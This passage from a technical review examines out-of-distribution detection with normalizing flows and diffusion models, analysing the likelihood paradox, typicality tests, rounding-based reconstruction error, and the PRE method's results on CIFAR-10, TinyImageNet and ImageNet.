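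log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det J_f(x)|

The first is the Gaussian density of the code. The second is the volume term, where J_f(x) is the Jacobian matrix of f at x and |det J_f(x)| is the factor by which f expands or shrinks volume near x. Suppose the data are single numbers with mean 10 and standard deviation 2. The flow f(x) = (x − 10)/2 maps 14 to 2, where the standard Gaussian has a density of 0.054. Since f halves every distance, the density of 14 is 0.054 × ½ = 0.027.

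### Why a high likelihood doesn't mean a familiar image

Detectors that flag images with a low likelihood can miss out-of-distribution images. In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues reported that models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to images of house numbers from SVHN than to CIFAR-10 images. Xiao and colleagues found the same problem in the VAEs they tested.

Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, attribute the reversal to image simplicity, which they measure by how well an image compresses. They simplified CIFAR-10 images by averaging blocks of pixels, made others more complex by adding noise, and ran them all through five kinds of flow trained on CIFAR-10. Simpler images had codes with higher density in all five flows. They also had a higher volume term in the three flows where that term can vary between images.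 A smooth, unfamiliar image can therefore gain likelihood from both its code density and its volume term.

Researchers were still working on this problem in 2026, as the title of *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) indicates.

### The typical set

Part of the trouble comes from the geometry of high-dimensional Gaussians. The squared length of z is the sum of d squared coordinates, each averaging 1, so the sum averages d and the length is close to √d. For CIFAR-10, d is 3072 and √d is 55.43, while the standard deviation of the length is only about 0.71. Nearly all samples therefore lie in a thin shell, called the typical set, between about 53 and 58 from the origin.

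The density is greatest at the origin, where it is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times the density on the shell. Samples still almost never land near the origin, because that region has so little volume. The textbook *Machine Learning* (2025) explains that an unfamiliar image whose code lies closer to the origin can have a higher likelihood than the training images.

The typicality test, which Nalisnick and colleagues and Choi and colleagues proposed, replaces the likelihood with the distance from the shell:

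| ‖z‖ − √d |

A code of length 60 scores 4.57. A code at the origin scores 55.43, although no code has a higher Gaussian density.

### What the length of a code leaves out

The typicality test fails when CIFAR-10 is the normal data and images of house numbers are the outliers, the pair that made the likelihood problem famous. Osada, Takahashi and Nishide found that the codes of house numbers also had lengths close to 55.4, and the test's AUROC was 47.9. The typical-set explanation is also incomplete for this pair. Codes of nearly equal length have nearly equal Gaussian density, so the higher likelihood of house numbers presumably comes mostly from the volume term.

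They suggest that two effects cancel out for house numbers. The flow would place these images outside the shell because they are unfamiliar, but their simplicity moves them back towards the origin, and they happen to land on the shell. Even simpler images end up inside it, where the test can detect them. The experiments with simplified images support the idea that simplicity moves images towards the origin. The cancellation remains a conjecture because nobody can observe where house numbers would lie without this effect.

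Osada and colleagues criticize the test for reducing a whole code to one number. Their example is the five-dimensional vector [√5, 0, 0, 0, 0], which has exactly the typical length but which they consider a likely anomaly because its first coordinate is extremely improbable. The example doesn't quite work, because a standard Gaussian has the same density at all points of equal length. This vector therefore has the same density as [1, 1, 1, 1, 1], about 0.0008. The first coordinate also isn't so extreme, since a standard normal value lies at least √5 from zero about 2.5% of the time.

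The more convincing objection is that a code's length discards its structure. In 3,072 dimensions, a code with 55.43 in one position and zeros everywhere else passes the typicality test, although only one of its coordinates is more than 1 away from zero. In 3,072 independent draws from a standard normal distribution, nearly a thousand should be. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) builds a detector on this idea, testing whether the coordinates of a single code look like independent standard normal draws.

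Images altered by the Carlini-Wagner attack are a less artificial case. Osada and colleagues split their CIFAR-10 codes into two parts, one of 2,688 numbers and one of 384. The first part tended to be longer than in normal images and the second shorter, so the total length looked normal. For example, if the first part grows from its typical length of 51.85 to 52.35, the second only has to shrink from 19.60 to 18.22 to keep the total at 55.43.

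### How rounding makes an invertible network fail

If f⁻¹ undoes f exactly, the reconstruction error is zero and can't detect anything. But a computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the computed inverse can be inexact. *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a coupling layer that multiplies a number by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789. The inverse subtracts the same constant and multiplies by 10.

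Suppose the inputs 1 and 2 each pass through ten such layers. Every layer cuts the difference between them to a tenth, so only 10⁻¹⁰ remains at the end. In the 32-bit format common in deep learning, neighbouring numbers around the size of these outputs are about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the computer will normally store the same number for both. The inverse then can't recover both inputs. Each layer also multiplies any rounding error by ten on the way back, so an error of 10⁻⁸ grows to 100.

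The general result uses the Lipschitz constant of the inverse, Lip(f⁻¹), which is the largest factor by which f⁻¹ can enlarge the distance between two codes in a given region. Let δ_z be the rounding error in computing the code and δ_x the error that the inverse computation adds. The inverse enlarges the first by at most Lip(f⁻¹), so

‖x − f⁻¹(f(x))‖ ≤ Lip(f⁻¹) · ‖δ_z‖ + ‖δ_x‖

Osada and colleagues combine this inequality with the assumption that images lie near a data manifold. They argue that the density falls so steeply just off the manifold that the flow needs a very large Lipschitz constant, and that the reconstruction error will therefore be large.

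That last step doesn't follow. The inequality only gives an upper bound on the error, so a large constant doesn't guarantee a large error. Suppose the inverse multiplies the first coordinate of a code by 1,000 and leaves the second unchanged. For a rounding error of 0.001 in the code, the upper bound on the reconstruction error is about 1. But if the rounding affects only the second coordinate, the actual error is about 0.001.

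Their account of images far from the manifold, such as random noise, has a different problem because it relies on the probability of a code, which the score never uses. Computing the score only involves mapping the image to its code and back. They suggest that the codes of such images have tiny probabilities, which lose significant digits and so increase the rounding error. For instance, they calculate that a Gaussian code of length 63.87 has a chance of less than 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ of occurring. But the density of a typical CIFAR-10 code is about 10⁻¹⁸⁹³, which is far too small for a 64-bit number, so normal images would have the same rounding problem. Longer codes do contain larger numbers, which computers round more coarsely, but a code of length 63.87 is only 15% longer than a typical one.

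### Evidence from exploding inverses

Behrmann and colleagues offer a better reason to expect smaller errors on familiar images. Maximizing the likelihood increases the volume term, which discourages the flow from compressing any direction too much around the training images. Because f⁻¹ stretches any direction that f compresses, training also keeps the inverse stable near those images, but not elsewhere. In a two-dimensional test, flows with affine coupling layers became unstable outside the square that contained the training data.

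They also measured reconstruction errors for two publicly available flows trained on CIFAR-10, Glow and a Residual Flow. The Residual Flow's design limits how far its inverse can stretch distances.

| Images | Glow: infinite errors | Glow: mean of finite errors | Residual Flow: mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0.000063 | 0.029 |
| SVHN | 0% | 0.000055 | 0.073 |
| Places (scenes) | 24.9% | 0.099 | 0.029 |
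| Textures | 37.0% | 0.078 | 0.020 |
| TinyImageNet | 38.9% | 0.16 | 0.035 |
| Uniform noise | 100% | – | 0.017 |
| Gaussian noise | 100% | – | 0.0072 |

Most of the Glow results support using reconstruction error as a score. The inverse failed completely on every noise image, and the finite errors on scenes, textures and TinyImageNet averaged more than a thousand times the CIFAR-10 error. House numbers are the exception, with a slightly lower mean error than CIFAR-10. The Residual Flow reconstructed noise better than CIFAR-10, so a detector that flags large errors would tend to rank noise as more normal than the training data. Whether unfamiliar images produce large errors therefore depends on the architecture and, even for Glow, on the dataset.

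A flow can reconstruct even familiar images badly. Flows are usually trained on images with a little random noise added, because pixel values are whole numbers and a flow needs continuous ones. Behrmann and colleagues searched within this noise range and found versions of training images that a flow reconstructed badly.

Unlike the Glow model in the table, the Glow models behind PRE keep the scale s(a) between 0.5 and 1, a change that Behrmann and colleagues recommend and that Osada and colleagues adopted to make the models more stable. Inverting a layer divides by the scale, so this division can at most double an error, whereas a scale of 0.1 would multiply it by ten. The change reduces the amplification that the unpenalized score depends on but doesn't remove it. Thirty-two doublings still enlarge an error about four billion times, and the changed layers have no overall limit on their Lipschitz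 constant because s and t also depend on the input.

### What numerical precision does to the score

Switching from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers makes each rounding error roughly 500 million times smaller, which shrinks both rounding terms in the inequality. Where the reconstruction error comes from rounding alone, it should shrink by a similar factor, and in exact arithmetic it would be zero for every image. The unpenalized score therefore depends partly on the number format. Higher precision might preserve the ranking of images, since all the errors would shrink together, but it would make the old threshold useless. Osada and colleagues don't report how precision affects detection.

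They also suggest that the reconstruction error roughly measures how far the flow's density departs from the true density near an image. *Embracing the chaos* (Xu and Campbell, 2023) gives a reason to doubt this. Xu and Campbell compared flows run in 64-bit arithmetic with a 2,048-bit version treated as exact. The numerical error grew exponentially with the number of layers, yet the computed densities often remained accurate. A flow can therefore be badly non-invertible in practice and still give good densities, although these flows modelled simple shapes and statistical problems, not images.

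With newer flows, the error depends even more on engineering choices. Ruscio, Hitge and colleagues (2026) note in *Normalizing Flow Maps* that current training methods add noise to the images partly to prevent a numerical loss of invertibility. One of their models lost its invertibility, and they restored it by phasing out this noise during training and running the trained model in 64-bit arithmetic.

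Fast decoding can introduce its own errors. *Accelerating Inference of Discrete Autoregressive Normalizing Flows by Selective Jacobi Decoding* (2025) uses an approximate inverse and reports a mean squared error of 0.00636 on CIFAR-10, which it describes as virtually negligible. That is true for generating pictures, but for a detector it means a typical error of about 0.08 per pixel value on familiar images, which would obscure rounding errors as small as those of the Glow model in the table.

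### The penalty and the full score

The penalty gives the score a component that doesn't depend on rounding. Osada and colleagues first compute

ξ(z) = −sign(‖z‖ − √d) · ((‖z‖ − √d) / √d)²

where sign is 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. They then move the code along the line through the origin, decode it and compare the result with the original image:

R_ξ(x) = ‖x − f⁻¹(z + λ · ξ(z) · z/‖z‖)‖

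The vector z/‖z‖ has length 1 and points from the origin towards the code, so λ · ξ(z) is the distance the code moves. The code moves inwards if it is too long and outwards if it is too short. Setting λ to zero gives the plain reconstruction error.

For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072, √d is 55.43 and λ is 50. Images altered by a PGD attack that may change each pixel value by up to 8/256 had codes with a median length of 63.87. Such a code is 8.44 too long, which is 15.2% of √d. The square of 0.152 is about 0.0232, and 50 times that is 1.16. The code therefore moves 1.16 towards the origin, to a length of 62.71. Other lengths give these shifts:

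| Length of code | Difference from √d | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| 45.00 | −10.43 | 1.77 outwards |
| 55.43 | 0 | none |
| 56.13 | 0.70 | 0.008 inwards |
| 58.00 | 2.57 | 0.11 inwards |
| 63.87 | 8.44 | 1.16 inwards |

A normal image's code, if its length is about one standard deviation from typical, moves by only 0.008, less than a hundredth as far as the attacked image's code. The gap is large because the shift grows with the square of the code's distance from the shell, so doubling the distance quadruples the shift. The attacked image's code is still well outside the shell after the shift, but the shift only needs to make the decoded image differ from the original.

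Dividing by √d weakens the penalty for larger images. The typical length of a code, √d, grows with image size, but the standard deviation of the length stays at about 0.71. With TinyImageNet as the normal data, √d is 110.85. The codes of CelebA faces had a median length of 116.81, which is 5.96 too long, and with λ at 100 a code of that length moves 0.29. For ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is 387.98. A code that is 5.96 too long is about equally improbable under the Gaussian there, but it moves only 0.024. This may help explain why the penalty barely changes detection on the larger photographs.

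Osada and colleagues chose λ after comparing detection results for several values on faces and PGD attacks, both of which also appear in their main tests.

### From a shifted code to a pixel difference

To check that moving a code has the intended effect, Osada and colleagues shifted the codes of 1,024 CIFAR-10 test images inwards or outwards by up to 11. The reconstruction error grew in proportion to the shift in both directions. Results were similar for CelebA faces.

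The size of the pixel difference, and therefore the penalized score, depends on both how atypical the code's length is and how much the inverse stretches distances near the code. In the earlier one-number flow with a standard deviation of 2, moving the code by 1.16 changes the decoded number by 2.32. If the standard deviation were 0.2, the same shift would change it by only 0.23.

That sensitivity is greater for detailed images. Osada, Takahashi and Nishide made small random changes to codes in a trained Glow model and found that the mean squared pixel difference rose exponentially with the complexity of the image. The penalty therefore probably raises the reconstruction error less for a smooth, unfamiliar image than for a detailed one whose code is equally atypical.

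A code of exactly typical length doesn't move, so its score is the plain reconstruction error. Osada and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty cannot help where the typicality test fails, as with the Carlini-Wagner images. They argue that the plain error still works there because the flow decodes all the coordinates of the code instead of reducing them to a length. This is reasonable, but it requires the rounding errors to distinguish the images.

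PRE might fail to detect images of house numbers (SVHN). In one Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, their codes had typical lengths, which would make the penalty close to zero. In another, their reconstruction error was slightly below normal. This failure is only a prediction, because the two results come from separate models and Osada and colleagues did not test PRE on SVHN.

### Why not a variational autoencoder?

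Osada and colleagues decided against using a VAE for this score, even though its training also pulls the codes towards a Gaussian. They rejected it partly because its reconstructions tend to be blurry, which gives even familiar images a large error. They also point out that its codes follow a Gaussian only approximately, so the length of a code is a poor measure of typicality. Finally, a VAE learns a low-dimensional representation instead of an invertible mapping, so their argument about rounding errors may not apply to it.

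Blur is the most practical objection. If familiar images already have large and variable errors, a small shift in the code may barely change the total error. The objection about invertibility matters less for the penalty, since moving a code before decoding it would change the output of most decoders. Osada and colleagues compared PRE with an ordinary autoencoder but did not test a VAE version.

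## Which datasets and attacks does the penalized score separate?

PRE separated every kind of anomaly that Osada and colleagues tested, with AUROCs between 92 and 100. Adding the penalty raised the average AUROC from 79.9 to 97.4 with TinyImageNet as the normal data, but only from 94.9 to 96.3 with CIFAR-10 and from 95.6 to 95.9 with ImageNet. The penalized and unpenalized scores use the same trained flow, so these tests directly compare one reconstruction error with and without a latent penalty.

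### The test design

Osada and colleagues trained a Glow model on each of the three normal datasets. Each test mixes 1,024 normal images with 1,024 anomalous ones. Some anomalies are images from other datasets, cropped and shrunk to the size of the normal images. These are CelebA faces, three kinds of LSUN scene (bedrooms, living rooms and towers) and, when CIFAR-10 is the normal dataset, TinyImageNet photographs. Others are pure noise, either left with every pixel value drawn at random or smoothed by averaging blocks of 2 by 2 pixels.

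The remaining anomalies are normal images altered by oblivious attacks. PGD could change each pixel value by at most 2/256 or 8/256, and the Carlini-Wagner attack ran with a confidence of 0 or 10. The CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 95.9% of unaltered test images correctly. The weaker PGD attack cut its accuracy to 5.6%, and the other three cut it to zero.

The comparison on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet includes nine other methods. Three correct the flow's likelihood, one is the typicality test, four use the attacked classifier's outputs, and one is the reconstruction error of an ordinary autoencoder. For CIFAR-10, this autoencoder compresses each image from 3,072 values to a code of 256.

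### CIFAR-10: a small gain almost everywhere

The table gives the AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the normal data.

| Anomalies | Autoencoder | Typicality test | Flow error, no penalty | PRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 67.4 | 84.9 | 92.5 | 93.6 |
| TinyImageNet | 80.3 | 84.2 | 94.2 | 95.7 |
| LSUN bedrooms | 73.7 | 90.4 | 95.9 | 97.4 |
| LSUN living rooms | 87.0 | 91.4 | 95.8 | 97.5 |
| LSUN towers | 7.8 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 95.9 |
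| PGD, 2/256 | 50.7 | 75.2 | 91.7 | 92.2 |
| PGD, 8/256 | 61.8 | 99.0 | 94.6 | 99.9 |
| Carlini-Wagner, confidence 0 | 50.0 | 51.1 | 96.1 | 95.0 |
| Carlini-Wagner, confidence 10 | 50.1 | 54.2 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| Noise | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 |
| Smoothed noise | 99.5 | 54.8 | 95.8 | 96.6 |
| Average | 66.2 | 79.5 | 94.9 | 96.3 |

The penalty improved ten of the eleven results, mostly by one or two points. The largest gain, 5.3 points, was on the stronger PGD attack, which gives images unusually long codes. The penalty worsened only the result for Carlini-Wagner images with confidence 0.

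With 1,024 images of each kind, an AUROC near 94 has a standard error of about half a point, so a single gain of one point doesn't mean much. Both scores rate the same images, though, which makes the difference between them more reliable than either AUROC alone. Osada and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much the results would change with another Glow model. They say that training on slightly shifted and mirrored copies of the images was essential for good detection, but give no figures for a model trained without them.

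Feature squeezing, which compares the classifier's output before and after a filter smooths the image, was the best of the nine competitors on CIFAR-10. Its average fell from 89.5 on CIFAR-10 to 42.6 on TinyImageNet. Osada and colleagues attribute the decline of the classifier-based methods to the TinyImageNet classifier, which has to choose among 200 classes and is only 66.5% accurate.

The attacks also put these methods at a disadvantage because they targeted the classifier that the methods depend on, while no attack targeted the Glow model. The stronger PGD attack gave the classifier such high confidence in its wrong labels that a detector based on low confidence had an AUROC of 0.0. Classifier confidence still had a higher AUROC than PRE, 98.9 versus 95.0, on Carlini-Wagner images made with the attack's confidence parameter set to 0. That attack can stop as soon as the label changes,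 which leaves the classifier with low confidence in the new label.

### TinyImageNet: where the penalty matters

With TinyImageNet as the normal data, the penalty made the difference between failure and success on four datasets.

| Anomalies | Autoencoder | Typicality test | Flow error, no penalty | PRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 14.9 | 97.5 | 46.7 | 95.6 |
| LSUN bedrooms | 20.9 | 98.8 | 62.0 | 99.0 |
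| LSUN living rooms | 32.9 | 99.4 | 62.3 | 99.5 |
| LSUN towers | 23.7 | 98.7 | 59.5 | 97.4 |
| PGD, 2/256 | 49.9 | 83.5 | 92.9 | 95.0 |
| PGD, 8/256 | 52.1 | 100.0 | 92.9 | 100.0 |
| Carlini-Wagner, confidence 0 | 50.0 | 51.9 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner, confidence 10 | 50.0 | 57.7 | 93.3 | 94.9 |
| Noise | 95.5 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| Smoothed noise | 70.4 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| Average | 46.0 | 88.7 | 79.9 | 97.4 |

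Faces and the three kinds of scene account for 92% of the total gain from the penalty. On the other six tests, the penalty added 2.3 points on average.

The unpenalized result for faces is hard to reconcile with the theory behind the score. If the flow's error reflected distance from the data manifold, faces should have had larger errors than TinyImageNet photographs, but an AUROC of 46.7 means they didn't. Osada and colleagues don't explain why. A penalty based on code length detects faces easily, because their codes were typically too long by about 6, which is more than eight standard deviations.

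The typicality test alone did slightly better than PRE on faces and towers, but it is close to guessing on Carlini-Wagner images, where PRE still works. Picking the better of the typicality test and the unpenalized error for each test gives an average of 97.3 on TinyImageNet and 95.5 on CIFAR-10, but an operator would have to know the anomalies in advance to do this. PRE averages 97.4 and 96.3 without requiring this choice. Osada and colleagues didn't test a weighted sum of the two scores, so we don't know whether shifting the code works better than adding them.

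### The reversed autoencoder scores

The autoencoder's 7.8 on LSUN towers would be the most extreme reversal in the study, but is probably a mistake, because Osada and colleagues report an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) of 66.4 for the same towers. The AUPR averages precision, the share of flagged images that are anomalous, over all detection rates.

These two figures can't both be right. With an AUROC of 7.8, the AUPR is highest when 7.8% of the towers score above every normal image and the rest score below them all. Even then, with equal numbers of towers and normal images, the AUPR is only about 38. One of the corrected likelihoods has the same problem on towers, with an AUROC of 5.0 and an AUPR of 58.8. A misplaced decimal point would explain both, since AUROCs of 78.3 and 50.3 would be compatible with the AUPRs, but that is a guess. If it is correct, the autoencoder's average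 on CIFAR-10 should be 72.6 instead of 66.2.

The reversals on TinyImageNet are more believable because the two measures agree there. The autoencoder rebuilt faces, rooms and towers with less error than the varied photographs it was trained on. Autoencoders often reconstruct smooth images with low error, which may explain this result. On three of the four attacks, the autoencoder's AUROC was within a point of 50 on both datasets, which suggests that the attacks' changes were too small to stand out from its ordinary errors. These results come from only one autoencoder design, though, and Osada and colleagues don't report trying other code sizes.

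One of PRE's own results has a similar conflict. For TinyImageNet against CelebA, an AUROC of 95.6 requires an AUPR of at least 86, but the reported AUPR is 70.6. The AUPRs for bedrooms and living rooms are also two to three points below the minimum their AUROCs imply. The CelebA AUROC is probably more reliable than the AUPR, because it fits a smooth series of results for different penalty strengths. The penalty helps a great deal by both measures, since the AUPR also rose, from 46.4 to 70.6.

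### Why the typicality test misses Carlini-Wagner images

The typicality test misses Carlini-Wagner images with confidence 0 because deviations in two parts of the code cancel out when the test measures the code's total length. Osada and colleagues found this by splitting each CIFAR-10 code according to Glow's structure. Glow sets aside half of the remaining numbers after each of three levels, first 1,536, then 768, then 384. These 2,688 numbers form the first part, and the remaining 384 form the second.

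The experiment suggests that checking the two lengths separately could be a simple fix for the typicality test. Osada and colleagues didn't build a detector from this idea or report an AUROC for either part. The split shows that the code holds information that its length doesn't capture, but not how that information produces a larger reconstruction error.

### Weak and strong attacks get similar scores

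The unpenalized error detects weak attacks almost as well as strong ones. Quadrupling the PGD limit from 2/256 to 8/256 raised the AUROC only from 91.7 to 94.6 on CIFAR-10 and from 94.0 to 96.4 on ImageNet, and left it at 92.9 on TinyImageNet. The same score also separated Carlini-Wagner images from TinyImageNet photographs far better than it separated faces, although such attacks usually change a photograph too little for a person to notice. A measure of distance from the manifold should depend more on the size of the change, and should separate faces more easily than Carlini-Wagner images.

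One possible explanation is the image format. Pixel values in ordinary images are limited to 256 levels, but the changes made in an attack can be much finer. The description of the attacks doesn't mention rounding the altered images back to 256 levels. Since the flow's error comes from rounding in the computer's arithmetic, it might be a response to the finer values rather than to the attack itself. If so, saving the attacked image as an ordinary image file could prevent its detection.

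This is a conjecture, but one could easily check it by adding random changes of the same size and precision to normal images and seeing whether the detector flags those too. Osada and colleagues don't report such a control, so the results on attacks are less secure than they appear.

### How much depends on λ

Osada and colleagues chose a λ of 50 for CIFAR-10 and 100 for the other two datasets after trying several values on faces and the weaker PGD attack. The table gives the AUROC for each value, and a λ of zero means no penalty.

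| λ | CIFAR-10: CelebA | CIFAR-10: PGD | TinyImageNet: CelebA | TinyImageNet: PGD | ImageNet: CelebA | ImageNet: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.5 | 91.7 | 46.7 | 92.9 | 94.7 | 94.0 |
| 10 | 93.4 | 93.0 | 80.0 | 94.1 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| 50 | 93.6 | 92.2 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 94.6 | 93.9 |
| 100 | 93.6 | 92.1 | 95.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |
| 500 | 91.9 | 89.2 | 98.4 | 92.5 | 93.0 | 92.4 |
| 1,000 | 90.8 | 85.1 | 98.3 | 90.8 | 88.9 | 89.3 |

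On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, any λ from 10 to 100 gives nearly the same result, but on TinyImageNet a λ of 10 would have lowered the AUROC for faces by almost 16 points. An operator with only normal images would have no way of knowing this.

Choosing λ on the test data probably didn't inflate the results much. The penalty still raises the average from 95.5 to 97.0 on CIFAR-10 and from 82.4 to 97.9 on TinyImageNet when the two kinds of anomaly used to choose λ are excluded.

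A very large λ makes PRE behave more like the typicality test, which on TinyImageNet detects faces well but the weaker PGD attack less well. Raising λ that far therefore improves detection of faces and worsens detection of the attack, so no single value is best for both.

On ImageNet, the penalty had almost no effect at the chosen strength. Osada and colleagues report an average over seven tests of 95.6 without it and 95.9 with it, and the largest single gain was 0.8 points. The penalty is weaker for large images, but making it stronger doesn't help. At a strength of 1,000, both ImageNet results in the table are about five points lower than without the penalty. This is likely because the codes of normal ImageNet photographs tend to be slightly longer than √d, so a strong penalty also raises the scores of normal images. Measuring from the usual length of the training codes instead of √d might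 avoid this. None of the nine competing methods ran on ImageNet.

### What the tests leave out

Osada and colleagues intend the method only for images that lie off the manifold. They deliberately exclude adversarial examples constructed to stay on the manifold, and they don't test any adaptive attacks. They expect that PRE would have difficulty detecting an on-manifold image whose code has a typical length.

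The choice of datasets somewhat favored the method. The tests include no near-OOD pair in the same format, such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The closest is CIFAR-10 against TinyImageNet, which also shows animals and vehicles, but the TinyImageNet photographs had to be shrunk from 64 by 64 pixels, and a detector may react to the shrinking. The tests also omit SVHN's house numbers, the best-known hard case for flows trained on CIFAR-10.

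The noise tests also have gaps. Osada, Takahashi and Nishide later ran the typicality test on noise averaged over larger blocks. Its AUROC was 36.9 for 4 by 4 pixel blocks with CIFAR-10 as the normal data, so the noise looked more typical than the photographs. PRE's penalty would tend to be smaller for such noise than for normal images, and detection would depend on the unpenalized error. On ImageNet, the typicality test scored 57.5 with 4 by 4 blocks and 61.8 with 16 by 16 blocks. The PRE tests on ImageNet used 2 by 2 and 32 by 32 blocks, where the typicality test does much better.

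### Later work

No independent group appears to have retested PRE. Osada, Takahashi and Nishide, three of its four authors, returned to flows in 2024 but neither cited PRE nor compared their new detector with it. The new detector measures the Gaussian density of each image's code and the image's complexity. They fit a mixture of three Gaussians to these pairs for 1,024 training images and flag an image whose pair is improbable under that mixture. Images of house numbers have codes of typical length but are simpler than CIFAR-10 photographs, so the combination detects them.

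The two studies share several tests with CIFAR-10 as the normal data. They trained their models separately, so small differences in AUROC mean little.

| Anomalies | Typicality, PRE study | Typicality, 2024 study | PRE | Complexity, Glow | Complexity, Residual Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | – | 47.9 | – | 91.5 | 93.5 |
| CelebA | 84.9 | 89.5 | 93.6 | 83.2 | 99.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 84.2 | 84.6 | 95.7 | 88.6 | 93.5 |
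| LSUN bedrooms | 90.4 | 90.8 | 97.4 | 87.0 | 94.0 |
| LSUN living rooms | 91.4 | 91.7 | 97.5 | 89.3 | 94.1 |
| LSUN towers | 89.7 | 89.8 | 95.9 | 88.4 | 91.9 |
| Smoothed noise | 54.8 | 57.3 | 96.6 | 99.2 | 100.0 |

The typicality results are similar in both studies, which suggests that this baseline is reproducible. PRE's published figures are higher than those of both new versions on TinyImageNet and all three kinds of scene, so by omitting PRE, the new study may have left out the strongest competitor on those images. Testing PRE on house numbers would have been just as useful, and the new study already had the flow and the images to do it.

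The 2024 paper also gives a reason for caution about the penalty, which measures only a code's distance from the origin. If simpler images get codes closer to the origin whether or not they are familiar, the penalty partly reflects simplicity.

Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-based Layer-wise Semantic Reconstruction for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, list PRE among the typicality tests. They compare their diffusion-based detector with a detector that uses Glow, but not with PRE.

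## Do diffusion models make reconstruction error more reliable?

Diffusion models make reconstruction error more reliable on some dataset pairs, but they can still produce the reversed scores seen in autoencoders. When images are compared pixel by pixel, a diffusion model still reconstructs house numbers with less error than the photographs it was trained on. Comparing images by a classifier's features has given better results. So has measuring how the diffusion model responds to small changes in its input, in work from 2025 and 2026.

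### Noise as an adjustable bottleneck

A diffusion model is a network that has learned to remove noise from images. Training mixes each image x with Gaussian noise ε:

x_t = a · x + b · ε

The noise level t sets the two factors a and b, whose squares add up to 1. At a moderate level, a might be 0.8 and b 0.6. At the highest level, a is almost 0 and almost none of the image remains. The network receives x_t and t and learns to predict the noise, which is equivalent to predicting the clean image. To generate an image, a program starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time.

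A detector adds noise to an image up to some intermediate level, has the diffusion model remove it, and compares the result with the original. The model fills in whatever the noise destroyed with what it learned from normal images. The noise acts as a bottleneck, and its level can be changed without retraining the model, unlike the size of an autoencoder's code, which is fixed before training. Some detectors of AI-generated images use the same procedure but flag images that come back almost unchanged.

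*Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (Graham, Nachev and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a model trained on house numbers. Its reconstructions of other house numbers still resembled the originals after 500 to 600 of the 1,000 noise steps. Its reconstructions of photographs and faces began to look different after 100 steps and barely resembled the originals by 400. Beyond about 700 steps, so little of the input survived that the model mostly generated new pictures.

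### Many noise levels and two distances

Their detector, DDPM-OOD, reconstructs each image from 100 noise levels, which avoids having to choose a single level. It measures each reconstruction's mean squared pixel error and its LPIPS distance from the original, which compares the activations that the two images produce in AlexNet, an image classifier. The detector expresses each of the resulting 200 numbers as standard deviations above or below its mean on normal validation images, then averages them.

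The table separates the effect of the diffusion model from that of the distance. The single noise level is 250 steps, and the last column is the full method.

| Normal / OOD | Autoencoder, pixels | One level, pixels | 100 levels, pixels | 100 levels, LPIPS | 100 levels, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 3.2 | 37.8 | 40.2 | 98.5 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 75.3 | 60.2 | 70.3 | 50.5 | 68.5 |
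| CelebA / SVHN | 2.7 | 67.3 | 77.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 42.1 | 80.2 | 86.3 | 98.3 | 99.0 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 99.4 | 90.4 | 97.3 | 92.3 | 99.0 |
| SVHN / CelebA | 99.9 | 94.2 | 99.7 | 87.5 | 99.6 |

With pixel error alone, the diffusion model raises the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers from 3.2 to 40.2, which is still worse than guessing. LPIPS accounts for the rest of the gain. Graham and colleagues scored their autoencoders only by pixel error, so we can't tell from this comparison how well an autoencoder with LPIPS would have done. AlexNet also learned its features from a large collection of labelled photographs, so the full detector depends on more than normal images. Adding the Mahalanobis distance of Denouden and colleagues to the autoencoder's error raised the AUROC only from 3.2 to 4.5.

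LPIPS does no better than guessing when CIFAR-10 is normal and faces are OOD, and adding pixel error raises the score only to 68.5.

Graham and colleagues also ran a harder test, using flipped copies of the normal images as the OOD images. DDPM-OOD's AUROC was 93.3 on upside-down faces but 63.2 on upside-down CIFAR-10 photographs. It was 50.5 on mirrored CIFAR-10 photographs, which is not much of a failure because a mirrored car still looks like an ordinary car. DDPM-OOD did much better on medical scans. When one of six kinds of scan, such as hand X-rays or head CTs, was treated as normal and the other five as OOD, the AUROC was always at least 99.3.

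### Masking and repainting

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting*, remove part of the image instead of covering all of it with noise. Their method, LMD (Lift, Map, Detect), divides the image into an 8 by 8 grid of squares and hides every other square in a chessboard pattern. The diffusion model fills in the hidden squares, starting from noise. After each denoising step, the program restores the visible squares from the original image, noised to the same level as the rest of the image, so that the model has to fill the hidden squares with something that fits them.

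The next attempt hides the other half, so two attempts cover the whole image. LMD makes ten attempts and takes the median LPIPS distance between the original and the repainted versions, because a single attempt can turn out unusually well or badly by chance.

Mask size involves the same tradeoff as noise level. If the mask hides very little, the model returns any image nearly intact, but if it hides everything, the model generates an unrelated image, which may be far from the original even when both are normal.

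In one test, a model trained on one face dataset had to distinguish 100 faces in a second dataset from 100 ImageNet photographs. It reached an AUROC of 99.1 with only one attempt per image. This is a far-OOD pair, and faces are a narrow category in which the visible half of an image largely determines the hidden half.

### Twelve dataset pairs

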